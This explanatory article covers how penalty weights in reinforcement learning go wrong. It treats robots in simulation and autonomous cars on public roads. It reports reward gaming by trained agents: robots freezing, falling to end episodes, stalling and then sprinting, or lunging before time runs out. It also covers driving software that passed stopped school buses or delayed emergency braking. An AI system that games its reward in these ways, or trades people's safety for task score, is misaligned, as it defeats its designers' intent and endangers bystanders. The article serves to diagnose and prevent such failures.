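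The reported totals for the second agent include one penalty and no covered squares, so it must have ended the episode still carrying a load, although Osei says that it neither hid dirt nor abandoned any. The penalty may have been too weak. The discount factor was 0.95, so a 2-point penalty at least 14 steps away counts for less than the 1 point the agent earns immediately for picking up the dirt. The agent's inputs also contained no clock, which would have made it hard to learn when the penalty was coming.

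## Why have walking robots learned to stand still?

Designers usually subtract points from a walking robot for effort and rough movement. Every step involves some of both, so even a skilled robot loses points by walking, whereas a skilled driving agent can finish a trip without losing any for collisions. Once upright, the robot loses the fewest points by standing still.

### What the penalties are for

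Walking robots usually learn in simulation, where falls do no damage and motors never overheat. The penalties stand in for the wear that the same movements would cause on a real machine. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, published all their weights for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kg and has 12 motorised joints. These are four of the penalties for walking:

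| Penalised quantity | Points lost per second | Problem on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Torque (turning force) | 0.005 × torque² for each joint | Motors heat up |
| Joint speed | 0.03 × speed² for each joint | Motors have a top speed |
| Change in torque between steps | 0.5 × change² for each joint | Limbs shake |
| Sliding feet | 2 × sliding speed for each foot on the ground | The robot loses its grip |

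Torque is in newton metres (Nm), joint speed in radians per second and sliding speed in metres per second. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) note in *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* that a motor's heat losses grow with the square of its torque, so squaring the torque makes physical sense. They also penalise collisions and sudden accelerations of the feet, because hard landings are loud and can damage the motors and the structure.

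When Hwangbo and colleagues trained the robot ANYmal to walk, it lost 1 point and the episode ended if its body touched the ground. A second policy, for getting up after a fall, had to allow such contact, so they penalised the force of impacts on the body instead, along with contact between the robot's own parts.

### Adding up the points for a clumsy walk

ANYmal earned points for matching a commanded speed and turning rate. The reward for speed, in points per second, was

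speed reward = 10 / (eˣ + 2 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is 4 times the speed error in metres per second. (The paper also multiplies the 4 by the length of a time step. That would make the reward almost the same at every speed, so it is probably a misprint.) A perfect match earns 2.5 points per second. The reward for turning has the same shape and a maximum of 1.5, so the robot could earn at most 4 points per second.

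With the penalties at full weight, the robot loses 8 points per second when a single joint is at its maximum torque of 40 Nm, and 4.3 points per second when a joint is at its top speed of 12 radians per second. Either penalty alone cancels all the reward the robot can earn.

A robot also gets points for standing still. If the command is to walk straight ahead at 1 metre per second, a motionless robot gets the full 1.5 points per second for not turning and about 0.2 for speed. Perfect walking adds only 2.3 points per second, so it scores higher than standing still only if the extra penalties for walking are below that amount.

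The next table applies ANYmal's reward weights to two invented robots, a beginner that walks at 0.8 metres per second and a skilled one that walks at almost exactly the target speed. Both need 6 Nm per joint to stand. Each figure is the number of points per second a robot loses by walking, minus the number it loses by standing.

| | Beginner | Skilled robot |
|---|---|---|
| Torque (8 or 7 Nm per joint) | 1.68 | 0.78 |
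| Joint speed (2 or 1.5 radians per second) | 1.44 | 0.81 |
| Torque changes (0.5 or 0.2 Nm per step) | 1.50 | 0.24 |
| Two sliding feet (0.2 or 0.02 metres per second) | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| **Total extra penalties** | **5.42** | **1.91** |
| Extra reward for walking | 1.96 | 2.32 |

With the penalties at full weight, the beginner scores 3.5 points per second less by walking than by standing, while the skilled robot scores 0.4 more. If all the penalties are multiplied by 0.3, the beginner loses 1.6 points per second to them and scores 0.3 more by walking than by standing. Penalty weights that suit a skilled robot can therefore prevent a beginner from ever becoming skilled.

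ANYmal's policy chooses a target angle for each joint, and an untrained policy of this kind holds the robot roughly in its normal stance. Hwangbo and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a policy that sets torques directly falls many times at the start of training. Starting in this stance probably also makes it easy for the policy to keep standing still as it trains.

### How ANYmal got moving

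Hwangbo and colleagues report that their robot moved unnaturally when penalties on torque and joint speed were low, and stood still when the penalties were high. They say standing still is a good *local minimum* when movement is heavily penalized, meaning that any small change to the policy worsens the score, even though a very different policy would improve it.

Their remedy was a penalty curriculum. The program multiplied every cost by a factor k, except the ones that measured the task itself, such as the speed error. The factor started at 0.3, and after each round of training the program replaced it with

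new k = k^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 makes it slightly larger, so k rises slowly towards 1 without passing it. By this formula, k reaches 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.9 after about 810. The robot first learned to follow commands and then to follow them gently.

They recommend a starting value low enough to keep the robot from tending to stand still early on, which a developer can check by watching the first hundred rounds. The other number, 0.997, should bring the factor to about 0.9 or higher by the end of training. They suspect that many other schedules that rise steadily to 1 would work about as well.

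On the real robot, the finished policy followed random joystick commands for five minutes without a failure. In a 30-second test with a new random command every two seconds, it was more accurate and used less effort than the best existing controller for ANYmal, which engineers had designed by hand:

| | Learned policy | Hand-designed controller |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed error (metres per second) | 0.143 | 0.231 |
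| Average turning error (radians per second) | 0.174 | 0.278 |
| Average torque (Nm) | 8.23 | 11.7 |
| Average mechanical power (watts) | 78.1 | 97.3 |

A separate policy for fast running reached 1.5 metres per second, 25% above ANYmal's previous record.

These results show that a robot trained with the curriculum can walk well, but they don't measure how much the curriculum contributed. The paper doesn't report how many runs ended with the robot standing still, or compare the robot with one trained with penalties at full weight from the start. Another part of the method, the learned model of the motors, was clearly essential. When the researchers replaced it with simpler models, the real robot's limbs shook violently and it fell before completing a step.

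The policy for getting up also worked on its first attempt on the hardware, but not every time. Relaxing the limits on joint speed raised its success rate to 100%. Those limits had apparently been a little too strict for the task, although the robot had still attempted it.

### The robot that waited and then sprinted

Rudin and colleagues, some of whom worked in the same laboratory, gave ANYmal a different task. It had to reach a target 1 to 5 metres away, and only its position in the last second of a six-second episode counted. In that second, it earned points at a rate of

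task reward = 1 / (1 + distance²)

where the distance is in metres, for a maximum of 1 point. The robot was free to choose its route and pace. It could slow down before an obstacle, which a robot that has to match a commanded speed can't do without losing reward.

The researchers argue that the penalties in this design no longer conflict with the task, because a robot that arrives on time is otherwise free to move gently. They can still conflict, though, because a robot that starts 1 metre from its target and never moves earns half a point. The trip is therefore worthwhile only if its penalties total less than the other half point.

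In training, the robot learned to stand still until the last moment and then run to the target. Rudin and colleagues attribute this to the discount factor, which makes later rewards and penalties count for less. Walking incurs larger penalties than standing, so the robot loses less discounted reward by postponing the walk.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each second of delay reduces the value of a point by 40%. A robot that walks steadily for five seconds loses 1 point per second. It could instead wait for three seconds and then sprint for two, losing 3 points per second during the sprint.

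| | Points lost | Points lost after discounting |
|---|---|---|
| Steady walk | 5 | 2.31 |
| Wait, then sprint | 6 | 1.04 |

The sprint strains the motors more and loses more points in total, yet the training program scores it higher. Raising all the penalties by the same factor would not change this ranking, because both discounted totals would grow by that factor.

The researchers added a penalty for stalling, which applies whenever the robot moves slower than 0.1 metres per second and is more than half a metre from its target. The robot can therefore wait at the target without losing points, but it could also avoid the penalty elsewhere by moving at 0.11 metres per second. In the example, the three seconds of waiting count as 1.96 seconds after discounting, so the stalling penalty must exceed about 0.65 points per second to make the steady walk the better choice. The researchers describe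 their penalty as small but don't give its weight or report how often the robots stalled before or after the change.

A second addition addressed early training, when the robot had no reason to move until it happened to end up near a target. The robot earned a bonus for moving in the right direction at any speed, and the program removed this bonus once the task reward reached half its maximum. This temporarily raised the reward for moving, whereas ANYmal's earlier curriculum lowered the penalties.

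When the reward period was too short, the robot learned to jump or lean towards the target just before time ran out. In simulation the episode ended before the robot hit the ground, but a real robot would have crashed.

With these additions, the simulated robot could cross gaps of up to 1.2 metres with a 95% success rate, compared with 0.15 metres for a robot trained to follow speed commands. The real robot jumped a 0.6-metre gap and climbed onto a 0.55-metre box.

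### Curricula that can also go down

ANYmal's penalty factor rose on a fixed schedule, whether or not the robot had learned to walk. Several recent projects tie the penalties to performance instead.

*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) trained a separate walking policy for each of roughly 1,000 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. Hand-tuning weights for each robot would have been impractical, so the program multiplied all penalties by a coefficient that started at 0. The coefficient rose by 0.01 after an episode in which the robot didn't fall and kept its average speed error below 0.4 metres per second, and dropped by 0.01 after any other episode. The penalties therefore took at least 100 successful episodes to reach full weight, and they kept rising only while the robot succeeded more than half the time.

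This rule can correct freezing by itself. If the penalties grow too fast and the robot freezes, it misses its commanded speed, the episodes count as failures and the penalties shrink again. This doesn't work for commanded speeds below 0.4 metres per second, because a robot can satisfy those by standing still.

The curriculum's stated purpose is to make training less sensitive to the exact weights. At full strength, some penalties would discourage a robot that has just started training. The robot can earn at most 3 points per step for following commands, while the penalty for joints near the end of their range has a weight of 120, averaged over all joints. If one of the 12 joints is in that zone, the robot loses 10 points, but only 0.1 when the coefficient is 0.01.

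One set of weights worked for every robot, but even with the curriculum, the researchers adjusted four weights for the humanoids to improve their gait. Among other changes, they raised the reward for matching the commanded speed from 2 to 3 and lowered the weight on foot forces from 0.008 to 0.006.

In *GeCCo*, Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2025) used levels instead of a continuous coefficient. Their robot, a newer ANYmal, had to put each foot on a chosen spot and hold it there before moving to the next set of spots. A robot that completed at least 10 sets in an episode moved up a level, and one that completed fewer than 5 moved down. The weight on misplaced feet started at 0 and rose by 0.25 per level. According to the paper, the curriculum is meant to make the task harder as the robot learns.

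When the robot completed one set of target spots, it received new ones, and all the feet that had been in the right place were now in the wrong one. The penalty for misplaced feet could then take away many points immediately after a success, which would have given the robot an incentive not to finish. Atanassov and colleagues therefore suspended the penalty for any foot that had not yet left its previous correct spot.

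That exemption made staying put safer than taking a step that might miss. The training program also ended the episode if the robot made no progress for 8 seconds. The robot earned a sizeable bonus for every time step before the end, so stopping the episode penalized it for standing still.

### Falling over to stop losing points

A robot that is losing points can also limit its losses by falling, if a fall ends the episode. Hwangbo and colleagues found this problem when choosing how to score speed errors. Under a more common formula, which subtracts points in proportion to the error, an untrained robot loses so many points that falling becomes the more rewarding strategy.

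Hwangbo and colleagues' formula avoids this problem because its value never drops below 0, however large the error, but the other penalties can still push the total below 0. With penalties at full weight, the beginner in the earlier table would earn at most 3.6 points per second and lose 7.6, counting the torque it needs just to stand. At 30% of that weight, it would lose only 2.3. A penalty curriculum can therefore make falling less attractive, as well as standing still.

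In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained policies that can control many differently built robots. They used a curriculum that multiplied the penalties by a coefficient rising from 0 to 1. At every step, the program added up the rewards and penalties, replaced any negative total with 0 (*clipping*), and then added a very small alive bonus that also grew with the coefficient. A robot whose penalties exceeded its rewards therefore still gained slightly more by staying up than by ending the episode.

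Clipping also affects whether the robot stands or walks. If walking clumsily and standing still both have negative totals, clipping raises both to 0, apart from the bonus, so the robot no longer loses anything by trying to walk. It also gains nothing until it walks well enough to score above 0, so low penalties at the start are still useful.

Clipping the reward at zero can also make the penalty for the worst moments too small. Suppose that a violent stumble carries a 50-point penalty in a step that would otherwise have earned 3 points. Without clipping, the robot ends the step 47 points down and needs about 16 good steps to recover. With clipping, it scores 0 and loses only the 3 points it would have earned. Neither further damage in that step nor a larger penalty weight can lower the score any more. This follows from the formula, but the paper does not report such a failure.

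Bohlinger and Peters also changed the rule for ending episodes. At first, an episode ended when the robot's body sank below 80% of its normal standing height. As the penalty coefficient rose, that limit fell towards 0. By the time the penalties reached full weight, collapsing no longer ended the episode, so the penalties continued.

### When the penalties are too weak for the hardware

When overly strong penalties make a robot stand still in simulation, its developers lose some computing time. If the penalties are too weak, the developers may not find out until an expensive machine has hit something. That risk discourages careful comparisons of low penalty weights on real robots, and much of the evidence comes from precautions that teams took.

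Hwangbo and colleagues found that training their robot to stand up after a fall was no harder than training it for the other tasks, but they had to revise the cost terms several times before it stood up safely. The work took about a week, compared with two days for walking. They attribute this largely to the difficulty of expressing concerns such as hard impacts, fast-swinging legs and collisions with fragile parts as cost terms. Some revisions may therefore have added missing penalties rather than raised ones that were too low.

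Rudin and colleagues also trained a version of their robot that earned its reward throughout the episode, so that arriving sooner brought more points. They kept the same penalty weights, which had been acceptable when the robot had time to spare but were too low here, and the robot learned to run to the target as fast as possible. The researchers did not transfer this version to the hardware because its aggressive movements might have damaged the machine.

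In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained small, inexpensive humanoids, which they describe as inherently fragile, to play one-against-one football. One of their penalties was for torque at the knees, because strong impacts can damage a real robot. The penalty did not make the robots overly cautious in their movements. On real hardware they walked at 0.57 metres per second, compared with 0.20 for the existing scripted controller, and got up from the ground in 0.93 seconds instead of 2.52.

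When researchers in the same project tried to train the whole game at once, the simulated players, depending on the set-up, either rolled around on the ground or concentrated on staying upright and never learned to score. The researchers solved this by training one policy to get up and another to score, then combining them. They treat the failure as a problem of reward design and exploration, so it is not clear evidence of an excessive safety penalty.

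A penalty that protects one robot can be wrong for another. If a heavier robot needs three times as much torque at each joint, a penalty on squared torque is nine times as large for the same walk. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, give this dependence on the robot as one reason to replace such penalties with explicit limits. Designers of walking robots often combine ten or more reward terms, and tuning them can take several months. A limit such as a maximum joint angle has a physical meaning, and a program can read it from the file that describes the robot.

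Kim and colleagues expressed the hardware limits and the style of movement as constraints, so they needed only three reward terms. They trained six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot and had to adjust only one reward weight.

The training method uses a *logarithmic barrier*, a penalty that stays small far from a limit and rises steeply close to it. Early in training, a policy may already be beyond the limit, where the barrier is undefined. The program therefore sets limits that the current policy can manage and guides it towards the real ones. Like a penalty curriculum, this gives the policy some leeway early on, but it loosens the limits instead of lowering the penalty weights.

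These limits apply to the expected amount of each violation, so a policy can satisfy them on average and still overload a joint occasionally.

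## Has a badly set weight been shown to cause failures on public roads?

The official records on Uber, Tesla and Waymo do not show that a badly set penalty weight caused any of their failures on public roads. Some of the failures resemble those in simulators, such as a car braking too late or standing still in traffic. But the records contain no penalty weights, and the causes that companies and investigators give are either unrelated to a weight or too vague to identify one.

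### What investigators get to see

Most of these records come from two US agencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends improvements, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls.

After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber gave investigators a summary of the car's data and a playback of what its sensors recorded. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the data covered when the software detected the pedestrian, how it classified her, where it expected her to go and how the car moved. Such data can show what the car perceived and did, but not how its software would have scored a different action.

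In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for more information about cars that had passed stopped school buses. The letter's 12 requests cover the cars' planned paths, the movements they predicted for other road users, and a brief explanation of the decisions behind each violation. NHTSA also asked for a dated description of every relevant design change since March 2020. None of the requests mentions weights or rewards, though a full answer might include them.

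Without the weights, it is easy to blame a penalty for something that another kind of setting caused:

| Setting | What it does | Example in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | Sets how many points an act loses, so that the software can trade it off against other goals | None given |
| Threshold | Allows or blocks an act when a quantity passes a limit | Uber's limit on how hard the car could brake |
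| Delay | Postpones an act for a fixed time | Uber's one-second wait before emergency braking |
| Switched-on feature | Carries out an act that the designers chose to allow | Tesla's rolling stop |

Any of these can reduce a car's safety somewhat in favor of speed or comfort, but a higher collision penalty would not shorten a fixed delay or switch off a feature.

### Uber's one-second delay

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

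According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software alternately labelled her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier positions each time the label changed. It also made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, it recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact.

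Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency. It defined an emergency as a situation that required the car to slow at more than 7 metres per second squared, or to change its braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the employee could take over. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

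After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The employee, who had been looking down towards her phone, began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

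Volvo's own emergency braking was inactive because Uber's set-up turned it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes were not able to prioritise one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three.

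The delay resembles an underpriced penalty because Uber accepted a higher risk of hitting someone in return for fewer needless emergency stops. A scoring rule can make the same trade. If p is the probability that a hazard is real, H the points lost for not braking when it is, and F the points lost for a needless stop, the car scores higher by braking when

p × H > (1 − p) × F

With H = 9 and F = 1, a car should brake once it is more than 10% sure that the hazard is real. If H is only 1, it should wait until it is more than 50% sure. But the NTSB describes Uber's delay as a fixed one-second period that began whenever the software detected an emergency. Nothing in that description suggests that a larger H would have shortened the delay. A larger collision penalty would also have made no difference while the software expected the woman to stay out of the car's path.

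Uber's software would not brake just to soften an impact. A penalty that is the same for every collision would have a similar effect, because it gives the software no reason to slow down once a crash is unavoidable. Here too, though, the NTSB describes a rule about when to brake, not a penalty score.

The delay may have mattered less than the limits on braking. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the software recognised the emergency. By a rough calculation, braking at once within both limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h to only 56 km/h, because the braking force could build up only slowly.

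The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to monitor the road. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its test drivers among the contributing factors. It also concluded that designing the system not to brake when a crash was unavoidable had made testing on public roads more dangerous.

Uber later shortened the delay in stages, checking the effects as it went, and then removed it. The company also let the car brake to soften an impact and raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. With the higher limit and no delay, the same rough calculation gives an impact speed of about 37 km/h. Uber also changed its radar frequencies so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

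Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was now testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before the crash. The result doesn't show that false alarms would have stayed rare at the old speed.

Other changes improved the software's predictions by keeping an object's earlier positions when its label changed and by allowing for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That would have prevented the death without any change to the collision penalty.

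### Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's cars rolled through stop signs because Tesla had given them a feature for doing so. In October 2020, it released the feature to a limited group of drivers who were testing its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with NHTSA, lists seven conditions that all had to hold:

- The feature was enabled in the car's settings.
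- The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
- It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
- Visibility was sufficient.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph (48 km/h) or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disabled the feature with an over-the-air software update. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries related to the feature.

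The behaviour seems to have come from an explicit permission rather than a low penalty for running a stop sign. Tesla describes an explicit list of permissions, and the remedy was to withdraw the permission, not to change a penalty. A low penalty could also lead a car to save time by breaking the rule, but its rolling speed would then probably have varied with the situation instead of ending at the same limit everywhere.

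### Waymo's cars and the school buses

Waymo's school-bus violations more closely resemble a weighting problem, because the company describes a conflict between two goals. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some of its driverless cars stopped or slowed for such a bus but then drove on too early.

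Waymo's software had features to keep its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After that, it sometimes identified the car as blocking a school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo had updated them all by 17 November. Waymo says the new software does not "prioritize moving to avoid impeding vehicles" over staying stopped for the bus.

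Waymo doesn't say whether that priority was a number, a fixed order of rules or something else. Even if it was a number, the failure began after a change in prediction. Imagine a car that loses 10 points for passing a stopped school bus and 15 for blocking one:

| | Estimated chance of blocking the bus | Average loss if it waits | Loss if it passes | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the release | 20% | 3 | 10 | Waiting |
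| After the release | 80% | 12 | 10 | Passing |

The weights are the same in both rows. Engineers could repair this car by correcting its predictions or by raising the penalty for passing to more than 15 points. One could also argue that 10 points was always too low and that better predictions had hidden the problem. The car's behaviour alone would not show whether the predictions or the penalty were at fault.

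The violations continued after the update. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, the last on 14 November. The Austin school district in Texas told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation there by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

At least one later violation involved a human mistake. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five non-Waymo cars also passed the bus. The NTSB had not yet determined a probable cause when it published this preliminary report.

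NHTSA later opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the update. The agency wants to establish the causes of those incidents, among other things, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026.

### Assertive cars and stalled cars

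Waymo has also said publicly that its cars were too timid. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive". He said that cars that are too passive become disruptive, and that the change was necessary to expand in San Francisco. In Bindley (2025), *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, he says that a car stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, for example, will now cross a double yellow line to get past it.

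The same article describes an illegal U-turn and a lane change without a signal, but Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents. In WUKY's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025), a radio interview with Bindley, the host attributes illegal U-turns and abrupt lane changes to the new programming, citing the company. In published remarks, Ludwick confirms a general change in driving style but does not link it to those violations.

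Waymo's cars could have become more assertive because the company lowered a penalty, accepted smaller gaps in traffic, added a rule for delivery trucks or improved its predictions. Over 100 million driverless miles, Waymo reports 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. That figure includes miles driven before the change, so it can't show whether the change made the cars less safe.

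During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at unlit traffic lights and blocked streets. One emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes, and at least 63 cars had to be retrieved manually, according to the news aggregator HeadTopics in *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix as New Crash Involving Child* (2026). The article gives no cause from Waymo or a regulator. The stalling resembles the paralysis that a safety penalty set too high can cause, but cars waiting for remote help would also stand still.

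An incident the following April looks more like a penalty set too low. An empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, slowed for a flooded road but then drove in. HeadTopics reports that the software had identified the water as possibly too deep. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service areas while it worked on a technical fix, but that restriction doesn't explain why the car drove in.

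### What an outsider would need to know

To blame a weight for any of these failures, an outsider would first need to know whether the software chose between actions by adding up a weighted score. If it did, the company would have to disclose the terms and weights in the version involved, and ideally in the previous version too. Research teams disclosed theirs for the audit by Knox and colleagues. The ratios between the weights would be enough, because doubling every weight doesn't change which action scores higher.

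The car's log would then have to include the score, broken down by term, for the path the car took and for the paths it rejected. For a school-bus violation, these scores would show whether the software recognised the stop arm, subtracted points for passing it and still scored passing higher than waiting. If the software subtracted nothing, either its perception failed or the penalty was missing. The company would also have to list any threshold, delay, feature or remote instruction that could override the score.

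The most direct test would be to replay the incident in simulation and change only the weight. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash shows that this kind of replay is possible, although it tested a whole new version of the software. If a planning program adds up penalties while the car is driving, a new weight takes effect at once. A trained policy may no longer use its reward function on the road, so the company would have to retrain it with the new weight, using several random seeds. The company would also have to run the changed software on ordinary trips to check whether a higher penalty made the car stall elsewhere.

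In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA already asks for further views of the planning that influenced a car's decisions where video does not fully explain them. The agency could also ask for the weights and the rejected paths' scores. It could examine these privately, but outsiders would then have to trust its conclusion.

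## How can a developer notice that a penalty is failing?

A developer can see every term in the score and rerun the training, which outside investigators usually can't do. But a developer who watches only the return can easily miss a failing penalty. Researchers usually judge agents by their average return, as GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) point out in *CORE-RL*, and this average gives little information about safety.

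A rising return doesn't show that the reward weights are right, because training pushes the return up whatever the weights are. The return rises when the agent completes more of the task or commits fewer violations, but also when it gives up a task that was losing it points.

A count of violations is also not enough on its own, because an agent records no violations if it never moves or if it ends every episode immediately.

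### A log with three columns

The invented log below covers three delivery robots that earn 10 points per arrival and have different penalty weights. Each row gives averages over recent episodes.

| Robot | Episodes trained | Deliveries completed | Bumps per episode | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1 point per bump) | 1,000 | 30% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| A | 5,000 | 70% | 2.0 | 5.0 |
| A | 20,000 | 100% | 2.0 | 8.0 |
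| B (20 points per bump) | 1,000 | 20% | 3.0 | −58.0 |
| B | 5,000 | 5% | 0.5 | −9.5 |
| B | 20,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| C (5 points per bump) | 1,000 | 5% | 6.0 | −29.5 |
| C | 5,000 | 10% | 5.2 | −25.0 |
| C | 20,000 | 20% | 4.0 | −18.0 |

The return rises steadily for all three robots. Robot A's gains come entirely from extra deliveries, while its bumps stay at 2 per episode, as expected when the penalty is too low. Robot B's bumps and deliveries both disappear, which is paralysis. Robot C does badly on deliveries and bumps but is improving on both, so it probably hasn't finished learning. It would still score higher by staying at the depot, so it could end up like robot B. The warning sign would be deliveries falling along with bumps.

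The log isn't proof that robot A's penalty is too low, because pedestrians may be walking into the robot or its sensors may be poor. Distance travelled and episode length are also worth logging, because a robot has more chances to bump into something if it drives further and fewer if it ends its episodes early.

### How benchmarks report safety

Ray and colleagues built this separation into Safety Gym. At every step, the program returns the task reward and, separately, a cost for each kind of hazard. In their experiments, the overall cost is 1 for a step in which the robot does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. They report three figures for each training run:

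- the average return per episode
- the average cost per episode
- the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of steps

The cost rate matters most for robots that train in the real world, where early accidents do damage even if the finished agent is safe.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning" set a limit on average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode and ranked every agent over the limit below every agent within it. This ranks a robot that does nothing above one that does the task well at a cost of 26, so a developer also needs to check the return. For Doggo, a simulated four-legged robot, a method that adjusts the penalty weight during training reduced the amount by which cost exceeded the limit by about 98% compared with an agent trained without penalties, but the average return fell to 0. Doggo could have been standing still or wandering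 about, and a developer could find out which by logging the distance it travelled.

A newer benchmark, *CRAX* by Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), also reports reward and cost in separate columns and calls an agent safe if its average cost is below 25. One of the methods they tested subtracts 1 point per unit of cost, which is a fixed penalty weight of 1. These are its results on three tasks at the easiest level, averaged over ten seeds:

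| Task | No penalty: reward, cost | Weight 1: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Push a block past hazards | 64.5, 227.7 | 26.9, 150.8 |
| Run within a speed limit | 5,376, 1,153 | 2,221, 1.0 |
| Move forward under a low ceiling | 5,230, 20.2 | 3,874, 15.0 |

The reward fell on all three tasks, but for different reasons. On the pushing task, the weight was too low, and the cost stayed at six times the limit. Another training method scored 64.3 points there at a cost of 24.4, so the task can be done safely. On the running task, the same weight almost eliminated speeding. On the low-ceiling task, the agent without a penalty was already within the limit, so the penalty cut the reward by about a quarter for safety that the limit didn't require.

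An agent can also be labelled safe and still be useless. In the hardest version of another task, a six-legged robot has to walk with four of its feet off the ground. Five methods count as safe there, with rewards between 0.0 and 0.1, and the benchmark's rule ranks the one with 0.1 first. Tomilin and colleagues don't say what these robots did. A robot standing on all six feet would incur a cost at every step, so these robots may well have fallen over early, which ends the episode.

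GS and colleagues deal with such cases by counting an episode as a failure if the agent either misses its goal or exceeds its safety budget, so an idle agent fails every time. Counting by episode also exposes erratic agents. If half the episodes have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 48, the average of 24 is within the budget, but half the episodes exceed it. The combined failure rate is useful for accepting or rejecting an agent, but a developer who wants to repair one still needs separate figures for goals and safety.

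### A checking procedure

The first of these checks needs no training at all, and the others need a trained agent or extra training runs.

1. Before training, score a harmful episode, a harmless one and a good one by hand. The good episode should score highest and the harmful one lowest. The delivery robot's weight of 1 point per bump fails this check, and seven of the nine driving reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined failed a similar one.
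2. Log the task reward before penalties, the number of violations of each kind, and task completion. If possible, count violations with a different detector from the one that triggers the penalty, because a loophole in that detector would also make the log look clean.
3. Run an agent that does nothing on the same test episodes. If the trained agent's results are about the same, it is probably paralyzed. On one SafeLife task, doing nothing outscored every agent in the developers' sweep.
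4. Train once without the penalty. If the agent still can't do the task, the penalty isn't the main problem. Safety Gym includes nine environments without hazards for this purpose.
5. Sweep the weight over a wide range, with several seeds for each value. If violations fall as the weight rises and the agent still does the task, the old weight was too low. If they don't fall, they may be unavoidable or have another cause.
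6. Test the agent with people or opponents it did not meet in training. Expert players, not the training scores, revealed that Sony's racing agents were ramming other cars.

An experiment by Tomilin and colleagues shows why developers should test a wide range of penalties. They varied the violation penalty in a method that also tells the agent how much of its safety budget is left. On a navigation task, the average cost was 93.6 with a penalty of 1 point, 92.8 with 5 points and 12.2 with 20. A developer who had stopped at 5 might have concluded that the penalty made no difference.

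The reward in the same sweep fell from 34.6 to 20.1 and then to −11.2, but these figures probably include the penalties. On a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the reward was −135.3 with the 20-point penalty, although the task's reward formula shouldn't give negative values. If the penalties are included, a low figure could come from an agent that does the task unsafely or from one that hardly does it at all.

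A low task reward can also have a cause unrelated to safety. On the block-pushing task, a method that adjusts its own penalty weight earned 25.3 points with its standard settings and 81.2 after the researchers tightened a limit on how far each update could change the policy. The safety cost was close to 25 both times. The penalty was therefore not what held the first agent back, although its low reward might have made it look too cautious.

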